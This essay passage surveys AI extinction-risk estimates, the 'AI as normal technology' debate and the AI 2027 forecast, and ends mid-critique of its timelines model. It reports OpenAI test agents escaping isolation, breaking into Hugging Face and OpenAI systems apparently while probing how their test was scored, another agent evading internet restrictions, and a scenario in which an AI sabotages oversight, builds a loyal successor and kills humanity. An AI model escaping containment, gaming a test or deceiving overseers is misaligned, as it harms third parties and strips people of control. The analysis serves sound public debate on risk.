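*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey answered by 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those contacted. The median answer to the general version of the question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. AI Impacts collected the next set of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After removing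 people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles as 1% and 25% and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

The doubling of the median is less dramatic than it sounds. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and across the three versions only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%. The mean, which a minority of very high answers pulls upwards, rose by only about two points.

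The question is also much broader than extinction. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability respondents gave was for everybody dying, and sees some evidence that the share is low. Only one version of the question has a deadline, a century away. The survey therefore can't support Hubinger's figure, which is for the death of all humans within a decade.

Small changes in wording can produce very different answers. In the latest edition, respondents expected an even chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. The organisers do not know why the gap is so large. AI Impacts also discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues, who gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the extinction risk in the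 form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower. That drop would turn 5% into about one in twenty million. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that somebody who meant 0.0001% would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a reasonable defence of the survey, but the experiment still suggests that some people have no firm estimate before they are asked.

A response rate of 10% or 15% leaves room for bias. The journal version of the 2023 paper *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups responded at similar rates. AI Impacts adds that respondents who had given the social impact of smarter-than-human machines little or no thought had the same median, 5%, as everyone else. A surplus of worried activists among the respondents therefore cannot explain the result. But the finding also weakens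 the survey's authority, because it suggests that studying the question has little effect on a researcher's estimate.

The latest edition probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. Self-selected groups can give far higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a public event at Harvard that used the question from *Thousands of AI Authors*. The audience's mean answer before the event began was 50.5%.

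It is unclear how seriously researchers take their own answers. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two surveys questioned different people in different ways, so they don't contradict each other. Still, one might expect a person who sincerely believed in a one-in-ten chance of extinction or something similar to name it as their main concern.

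### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these numbers. They made the case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay they published on AI as Normal Technology in 2024 and reissued there in autumn 2026 as p(doom) spread through public debate. In the preface to the new edition, they object that a probability of extinction by AI looks like the output of a tested method when no such method exists. They say they do not accuse forecasters of meaning to mislead and have no quarrel with forecasting in general. They argue that a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by induction, deduction or personal judgement.

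Induction means reasoning from past cases. An insurer estimates your chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction by AI has no useful reference class. People have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these helps predict whether engineers will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this is a matter of degree, since choosing a reference class always takes some intuition. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, defends using reference classes even for unusual political events such as a Greek exit from the euro.

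Deduction can work without a record of past disasters if it rests on a reliable theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to estimate how big an asteroid would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin the world's harvests. AI risk depends on technical progress and the behaviour of governments, and nobody has comparable equations for those.

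The remaining basis for such a number is personal judgement. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that a subjective probability measures a person's confidence, not a property of the world. The formal rules require only consistency, so someone who gives extinction a 10% chance must give survival 90%. Consistent beliefs can still be badly wrong. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why* describes how one blogger's estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in just over a year. Because the estimate can grow fivefold in that time, its two decimal places mean very little.

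Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the guesses are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions would not reveal the error. The two calculate that an otherwise perfect forecaster who never went below 1% would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the fault reliably showed up under one common scoring rule. They leave aside the reasons why forecasters might guess too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it does not help to estimate the risk.

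Greater agreement between forecasters would not necessarily make their estimates more reliable, because they can copy one another. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0%, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The most likely explanation is that the models learned the figure from polls and articles in which it appears. People who read the same articles may also be repeating it.

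The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times, writes that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless". She is right that when estimates differ a hundredfold, most of them must be far from the truth. But our ignorance is not a reason to think the risk is small, and her view that the lower estimates are probably closer to the truth is also a guess. These figures are easily misreported. The newspaper's column attaches Hubinger's 10% to 2030, but his deadline was 2036.

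### Deciding without a reliable number

AI Impacts accepts that its respondents' forecasts are unreliable, but replies that every policy implicitly relies on some guess about the future. Suppose a measure would certainly prevent extinction, but a government considers its drawbacks as bad as the loss of 8.3 million lives, or a thousandth of humanity. If the government rejects the measure, it is acting as though the risk of extinction were below 0.1%, even if no official has stated that number.

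The reply doesn't make anybody's guess more accurate, but it shows that declining to estimate the risk is not neutral. Narayanan and Kapoor face this difficulty when they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. They leave the argument for a later essay. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

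Governments often prepare for dangers whose probability they cannot calculate. They stockpile drugs against influenza strains that have not yet appeared, and build sea walls without knowing how much ice will melt. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that risk analysis already has better tools for such cases than a single percentage. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six. If you had to name a single probability, you might say one in three, the proportion among the sides you have seen. Lohn calls the lowest figure Belief, the strength of the evidence in favour, and the highest Plausibility, what remains after you subtract the evidence against, with the gap between them being ignorance.

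A single percentage doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. One expert might say 25% because a quarter of the evidence points to extinction and three-quarters points against it, with nothing left unknown. Another might have almost no evidence, 0.1% for extinction and 0.3% against, and also say 25% because the ratio is the same. A minister would want to know which kind of expert was speaking. Lohn therefore suggests asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against the disaster.

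The economist Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, doubts that exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI. He recalls a maker of mainframe computers whose planners forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been accurate, but they had not asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government cannot use a percentage chance of extinction to work out what would cause it or which defence to build.

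Most estimates also leave out what the forecaster assumes governments will do. If people expect to deflect an approaching asteroid, they may give it little chance of hitting the Earth, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection. Similarly, some forecasters may put the risk from AI low because they expect strict regulation. If a government cited their low estimates as a reason not to regulate, it would remove the reason they were low. To decide on a policy, officials need at least two estimates of the risk, one with the policy and one without.

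### Expected loss and Pascal's wager

With both estimates, a government can weigh the policy by its expected effect on lives. The expected loss is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction gives an expected loss of 830 million lives. A 0.1% chance gives 8.3 million, roughly the population of New York City. The calculation compares a small chance of an enormous loss with the certain costs of preventing it. Neither figure is a prediction of how many people will die, since extinction would either kill everybody or not happen.

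A policy's value depends on how much it lowers the risk. If it removes a tenth of a 10% risk, it saves 83 million lives in expectation. If it removes a tenth of a 0.1% risk, it saves 830,000. Either number would justify serious effort, and one reader of Hanania's article thought that risks of 2% and 17% called for very similar policies. The difference matters when the policy itself does serious harm. Suppose a pause in AI development delayed new medicines and five million people died as a result. If the pause removed a tenth of the risk, it would be well worth it at 10% and a bad mistake at 0.1%. The estimate that it removes a tenth would also be a guess.

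Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this reasoning can let tiny probabilities justify extreme conclusions, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have been born. If that were ten thousand trillion people, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of ten million lives. Almost any story about the end of the world could then justify almost any sacrifice. Someone could also invent a story in which pausing AI dooms humanity because only a superintelligence could have saved it from some other danger. The calculation would then give vast expected losses both for pausing and for not pausing.

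This objection has little force against someone with good grounds for 10%. That probability is not tiny, and the expected loss is enormous even counting only people alive today. The objection has more force against arguments that begin with a small chance nobody can rule out. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* holds that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A reader objected to this starting assumption because the breakthrough could come in any of a great many decades. Uncertainty alone cannot justify giving every imaginable danger a 1% chance, because if more than a hundred dangers each had that chance of being the first to end the world, the probabilities would add up to more than 100%.

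Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk from AI is negligible. The reader who questioned their confidence replied that policies should also help if the risk is high. Tighter security at laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens could meet both standards, and people with very different estimates of p(doom) could support it. A long halt to AI development is much harder to justify if the risk is negligible, so its supporters have to persuade others that the risk is closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

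## The view that society will adapt to AI as it did to earlier technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor also have their own account of how AI will change the world, in which extinction within a few years is unlikely. They set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and later renamed their newsletter after it. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed whole societies, but over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) remark in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that only in Silicon Valley could anyone consider this view sceptical.

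Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that AI does good or harm when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it. Companies, professions, courts and governments therefore get many chances to slow it down or change how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that much of what limits an AI's power lies outside the AI, so it could not remove those limits by improving its own design. They consider this the most typical outcome, but give no probability for it. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

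### Why electric factories took forty years

The essay *AI as Normal Technology* describes four stages in a technology's path from laboratory to society. Narayanan illustrates them with computer programming in a talk of the same name. Researchers invented large language models, and companies used them to build editors that write code. Individuals are now learning to make simple apps with these editors. In the last stage, organisations and habits change to suit the technology, and software might become so cheap that everybody has their own.

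Only the first stage can happen very quickly. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but their progress took over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill somebody.

Hospitals have similar reasons for caution. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, including in decisions about criminals and children at risk, and found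 that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They expect the most dangerous uses of AI to spread slowly too, partly because regulators pay most attention to those uses.

Factory electrification is their main historical example. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, and factories began to use electric motors about two years later. Yet steam engines still drove around 80% of American factory machinery at the turn of the century, according to Devine (1983). The economist Paul David joked that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". His paper, which made the episode famous, was about the similar disappointment with computers (David, 1990).

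The motors worked well, but the factories had been designed for steam. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long system of shafts and belts, and the machines had to stand near it. The History News Network explains that owners at first replaced only the engine with a large electric motor, and productivity barely improved. It rose much more when they gave every machine its own motor. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to David's paper, describes the changes this allowed. Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafts, so they could be lighter and have a single storey. Owners could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, and repair one section without stopping the rest. Workers also had more decisions to make, so they needed more training and different contracts.

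Electricity overtook steam by 1920 and drove about 78% of factory machinery by 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the sharp rise in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, nearly forty years after Edison's power station opened. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a similar delay would put the main economic benefits of chatbots in the early 2060s.

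The comparison with electricity is useful for predicting when AI will make people richer, but much less useful for predicting when it could hurt them, because a badly insulated wire could kill somebody as easily in 1882 as in 1929.

### How quickly people are taking up AI

About 1.2 billion people, roughly one in seven, use ChatGPT every week. American firms have adopted AI more slowly. The share that told the Census Bureau they used it rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August. At that rate, the share would reach half in early 2031.

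People who expect rapid change emphasise the first number, because no factory owner in 1882 could get an electric motor on the day he heard about it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the right measure is how much people use a technology and what they use it for. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a forty-hour week. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that "think" at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

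Those figures are old for such a fast-moving field. The Census survey also counts a bank and a corner shop as one firm each, and a firm can answer yes even if it only uses AI to write the occasional advertisement. Still, a rise of four percentage points in eight months looks more like the spread of earlier office technology than a sudden transformation of the economy.

In computer programming, by contrast, the journalist Jesse Singal writes that a large and growing share of programmers no longer write code themselves but supervise AI agents that do (Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*). Narayanan and Kapoor can explain this, since programmers can usually test code quickly and undo mistakes easily. But programming is also a large part of AI research. An AI company could automate much of its own work while most other firms had barely begun, so slow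 adoption in the wider economy is weak evidence against recursive self-improvement.

AI might also speed up its own adoption. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI might itself study how a company works, rewrite its software and teach the staff to use it. Or a firm might give an AI the same job as a remote employee and reorganise very little. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

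Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technology often cannot speed up the slowest steps. American air traffic control still depends on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the harm from the delay. An AI might design a replacement very quickly, but people would still have to agree on it, pay for it and trust it with aircraft. The argument seems right about air traffic control but less convincing for a new company that starts with AI and has no old system to replace.

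So far the evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the pace of economic change. But an AI could be dangerous long before most dentists and builders use it. Slow adoption protects most against one route to disaster, in which companies and governments gradually hand over so much power to AI that they cannot take it back. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) examines whether AI is normal in their sense. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs, but is far more worried about biological and computer attacks.

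Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that recursive self-improvement is close, and think it would not produce a superintelligence even if it happened. In a footnote to their guide, however, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. This concession is significant because most people who fear extinction by 2030 expect AI to improve itself.

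### Whether defenders can keep up

Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Thompson in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They accept that slow adoption does not protect people from criminals, who can try a new tool without institutional approval. Safety then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the technology. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

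Their best example is computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find weaknesses in software far faster than an unaided person can. Defenders gained more from these programs than criminals did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. On the early internet, which was much less secure, fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and worms caused billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and updating their software more reliably.

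The main alternative is to stop dangerous AI from spreading, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would delay the spread by a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A cheaper training method could then defeat the policy at once. They also worry about how far the controls would extend. The American government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, but later dropped most of the restrictions, and online banking now depends on that software.

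Narayanan and Kapoor are confident in defenders, but if organisations are slow to adopt new technology, they will also be slow to adopt new defences. They partly recognise this problem, and name schools, hospitals and power grids among the places at real risk. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations" that depend on old software and have too few security staff. Slow adoption can protect a hospital from a bad diagnostic tool, but it could also leave the hospital exposed to an attacker with a good hacking tool. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that the balance between attack and defence is "not predetermined" and depends partly on decisions people make now. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect those decisions to come easily, because they consider the US federal government bad at the patient, cooperative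 work that resilience requires.

For biological attacks, they recommend checking orders for synthetic biology products, tracking dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures could work even if an AI supplied perfect instructions, for the practical reasons Xing gives. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, reached a similar view in 2025 after studying nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule out extinction from any of these, but found that each would require human action and that anyone attempting it would face "significant constraints", as the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports.

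These are good reasons to think that killing everyone would be very hard, especially soon. But the comparison with computer security makes adaptation look too easy. A company can restore its files from a backup and send an update to millions of machines overnight. Vaccines take months to make and distribute, and deaths in the meantime can't be reversed.

Resilience is also mainly a defense against people who misuse AI. For an AI that pursues aims of its own, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on control, which means restricting what the system can do and checking its work, whether or not its makers managed to give it good aims. They say this requires no scientific breakthrough and doesn't look particularly hard.

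### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

Steven Pinker has other reasons for doubting that AI will kill everyone. In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined but published an open letter to Alexander in the magazine Quillette. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, Pinker wrote that doomsday stories confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate and assume that an AI would pursue a single goal obsessively. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI agents seriously, but thinks careful engineering, independent oversight and human control would address them better than talk of the apocalypse.

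Pinker also admitted that he had underestimated language models and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. The second admission weakens the case for adaptation more, because society can adapt well only if companies take reasonable care.

The letter's argument about power-seeking is old, and MIRI replies that an AI could seek power merely because power is useful. Pinker's argument about intelligence is more interesting. He thinks people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Pinker says that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In remarks that appear in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he had complained that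 such people start with a few assumptions and keep "throwing in one dubious assumption after another".

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the philosophical difficulties with the word. The AIs that translate best also tend to write better sonnets and make better political forecasts. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single general factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI test scores. He accepts that today's systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, but expects them to keep improving until even their weakest abilities exceed ours. He also reminds Pinker that Pinker's own predictions about earlier language models failed.

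Alexander thinks a future AI could be smarter than a person in the same plain sense that a cruise ship is bigger than a person. To illustrate this, he cites a joke paper from 2017, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which argues that no machine could be larger than a human because size has many dimensions, and a snake can be longer than a person but much less tall.

He is right that machines could surpass us even if the word is vague, but this answers only half of Pinker's argument. Even if we know that an AI is brilliant, we don't know how many experiments it would need to design a weapon, just as we can't tell from a cruise ship's enormous size whether it can get up a shallow river.

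### Diminishing returns and rival machines

Extra intelligence may stop being useful after a certain point. Hanania, in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, gives two ways this could happen. Some problems are so easy that being cleverer doesn't help. Once you understand why five times five is twenty-five, a higher IQ won't help you understand it better. Other problems are too hard for anyone. A very clever person might give better advice than a dull one on how to bring democracy to China, but Hanania doubts that a genius would do much better than the very clever person. He thinks most problems fall into one of these groups, and that we overestimate intelligence because we pay so much attention to the few that don't.

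Hanania then asks how an AI would learn to take over the world. A chess program can practise millions of times because its simulated game is identical to the real one. Nobody has an accurate simulation of world politics, and the complexity of a group grows faster than the number of people in it. Three people form three pairs, for example, while six form fifteen. An AI could proceed one step at a time without a complete plan, but he expects each step to be harder than the last. Fooling a few engineers would not show that it could take over a state. A slower takeover would also give people more time to respond, perhaps by building other AIs to stop it.

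Hanania wrote this when ChatGPT was new, called himself a complete novice on AI, and said his confidence was "pretty low". In a follow-up, he gives the most important objection from his readers, which is that killing people is easier than controlling them. An AI trying to govern China would need millions of people to cooperate, but one trying to kill everyone might not need to understand politics at all. This objection makes his political examples much weaker, but an AI would still need experiments, materials and factories, which are probably better examples of the limits of intelligence.

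Hanania writes that conversations with Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson also influenced him. Hanson, who has disagreed with Yudkowsky about this since 2008, argues that progress usually comes from many small improvements across the economy rather than from one brilliant insight. If that holds for AI, one system is unlikely to improve itself fast enough to leave all the others behind.

Toby Walsh's argument about social friction depends less on any theory of intelligence. In his Information Age article, he compares the spread of data centres to the story of the AI that covers the world in paperclip factories, and points out that people are increasingly resisting the data centres. Residents can object to a building they can see, but it would be much harder for them to object to something an AI did in secret or to a project their own government badly wanted.

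The argument from competition allows for much faster progress. Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI (not to be confused with Arvind Narayanan), made it on the podcast Doom Debates, whose host, Shapira, thinks the danger is grave. Prakash Narayanan predicts that AI will start to improve itself within a year, and thinks it may already be smarter than any person. Yet he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", although elsewhere in the episode he allows up to 5%. He calls AI a "multiplayer game" and argues that many systems will compete, that somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that the physical world moves too slowly for any one system to take over.

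Competition may well stop a single AI from taking everything, but it would not necessarily protect people. European empires competed fiercely for centuries, which kept any one of them from ruling the world but did little for the peoples they conquered. Rival AIs might also find it useful to cooperate, especially if most of them are copies of the same model.

### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 tested several of these ideas. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents, which it had meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, and between 11 and 13 July about 700 of them took part in a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

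OpenAI did not notice anything until Hugging Face told it, according to Singal, even though the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says the company concluded on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

OpenAI then tightened its controls and stopped internal work that did not meet them on its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. In August, Axios reported that the company had also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later.

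On 20 September another agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. By the end of the month OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shapira reports in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a METR representative had testified to the Senate about the incidents.

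A Los Angeles Times columnist blames the people in charge, arguing that systems like these remain under human control and that their handlers encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention. If so, governments have long experience of making careless companies take more care. But it is hard to say that OpenAI controlled its agents when it did not know what they were doing.

Supporters of the adaptation view can fairly point out that the system worked in the end. The victim spotted the attack, outside investigators published their findings within seven weeks, and OpenAI delayed valuable products. None of this required a new science of alignment or a worldwide ban. People who fear extinction can ask why OpenAI had to learn of the attack from the victim, and why another agent got past its restrictions two months later.

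The break-in is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim, because the agents did real harm while OpenAI was still testing them. They could answer that giving an agent tools and a possible route to the internet already counts as using it. But most of the protections in their account, including cautious customers, professional rules and slow adoption, cannot restrain a system that has no customers yet. The incident also makes control look harder than they suggested, at least when a company is rushing.

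It also gives little support to the hope that AIs will keep one another in check. About 500 of the agents did not join the attack, but OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face, not from them. All the agents came from one company, however, so this is weaker evidence of how systems from rival companies would behave.

Prakash Narayanan told Shapira that he expects much crazier incidents than this one but still rules out the death of every human. If he means a probability of zero, no incident could raise it, and that is the same mistake as treating an AI's good behaviour as no evidence of safety.

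Most earlier adaptation also came after something went wrong. American regulators introduced limits on trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Companies made the internet safer after teenagers showed how easily they could break it. This way of learning works well when many people survive to investigate an accident, which would not be the case after extinction. The adaptation view therefore depends on early failures being survivable and similar enough to later ones for the lessons to be useful.

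The summer's break-ins met the first condition. They may not meet the second if agents become far more capable by 2028. A nine-day delay in tracing an attack could then matter much more than it did in July.

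## How soon: the AI 2027 scenario and the dispute over dates

The best-known account of how recursive self-improvement could lead to extinction within a few years is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote it with three co-authors, including Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting project. Scott Alexander made the text more readable. Kokotajlo's rougher scenario from August 2021 got many things wrong, but it correctly predicted broad export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance.

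### From automated coding to superintelligence

The scenario follows an invented American company called OpenBrain. By early 2026 its AI helps so much with programming that research on better algorithms goes 50% faster, so the company does in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. The authors call this a research multiplier of 1.5. In 2027 the multiplier rises steeply, as the AI Futures Project shows in a summary of the scenario:

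| Date in the scenario | What the AI can do | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | The coding work of the best human engineer, faster and cheaply | 4 |
| August 2027 | All the mental work of AI research, at the level of the best human or above | 25 |
| November 2027 | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 |
| December 2027 | Every mental task, much better than the best human (superintelligence) | 2,000 |

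In the scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder in March 2027, each working at thirty times human speed. Its research on algorithms goes only four times as fast as it would without AI, because experiments still need computing power and the AI is poor at choosing which ones to run. Overall AI progress speeds up even less, since about half of it comes from adding computing power, which grows at its usual rate. When research on algorithms reaches ten times its normal speed in June, AI as a whole improves only about five times as fast.

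In September, researchers find signs that the latest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging work that could expose its real aims. Somebody leaks their memo about it to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system. The story then has two endings.

In the worse ending described by the AI Futures Project, the company keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. The American government gives the successor more and more control of the economy and the armed forces. In 2029 the successor and its Chinese counterpart agree to create a joint AI, which both countries wrongly believe will serve them. Robot factories spread until people are in the way. In mid-2030 the AI infects almost everyone with biological weapons, then triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and drones kill the few survivors.

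In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and go back to systems whose reasoning is written in plain English. They eventually build a superintelligence that obeys the committee. Humanity survives, but a small group of people has power over its future.

### How likely the authors thought it was

Kokotajlo told an interviewer at the launch that AIs would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so" (The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, 2025). The local newspaper Cityview (2025) said the authors had released a forecast of "total extinction", though it also said that the death scene came from the grimmest version.

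In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note to prevent misunderstandings. It said the authors did not know when anyone would build AGI, and that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year at publication, though their medians were somewhat later. To use invented figures, someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance, and 2029 and 2030 a 10% chance each, and spread the rest over later decades. Their most likely year would be 2027, but they would think there was an 80% chance that 2027 was wrong, and their median would be 2030.

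Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. That median later moved to 2028, partly because of the team's own modelling. Lifland also said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true as written, so this aim does not mean the team expected events to follow the scenario's exact sequence. They thought the progress described for 2027 might happen up to five times faster or slower, so that year's events could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

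The AI 2027 team wrote the worse ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them at each step, and added the hopeful one afterwards.

### The model behind the dates

The date for automated coding comes from *Timelines Forecast*, which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) produced with the forecasting company FutureSearch. The forecast assumes that no war, pandemic, government slowdown or supply problem delays progress.

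Their simpler method extends a trend measured by METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AIs. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes 80% of the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon of any AI was 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how long the horizon must be before an AI can replace the best engineers, and how quickly it doubles. Their central guess for the doubling time was 4.5 months. They gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

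A rough calculation with their central values, counting 2,000 working hours to a year, shows how much these guesses matter:

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 16 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The full model adds a few months for making the system fast and cheap enough. It then shortens the whole period, because AI should speed up AI research before it can do all of the coding. In an example from the forecast, research starts 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI and ends 8.5 times as fast. Halfway there, it should have been 1.87 times as fast, but a mistake in the code made it 3.06. The forecasters reported the mistake in December 2025 and said it had moved the model's median by about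 nine months.

The second method, which they preferred, starts from the date when AI matches the best people on a set of short research-engineering tasks. It then adds time for what those tasks leave out, such as working with very large programs or without anyone to check the result. Lifland's central estimates for these gaps add up to about 43 months of progress at the 2024 rate, and FutureSearch's to about 75.

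Allowing for factors outside the models, the median dates for automated coding were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch, all later than 2027. Lifland's range, which he thought 80% likely to contain the right date, ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. In explaining its later date in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch warns that forecasting inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

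### titotal's criticism

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique and called the model "pretty bad". The main target was the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one takes 10% less time than the last, the total time approaches 45 months however many doublings there are:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

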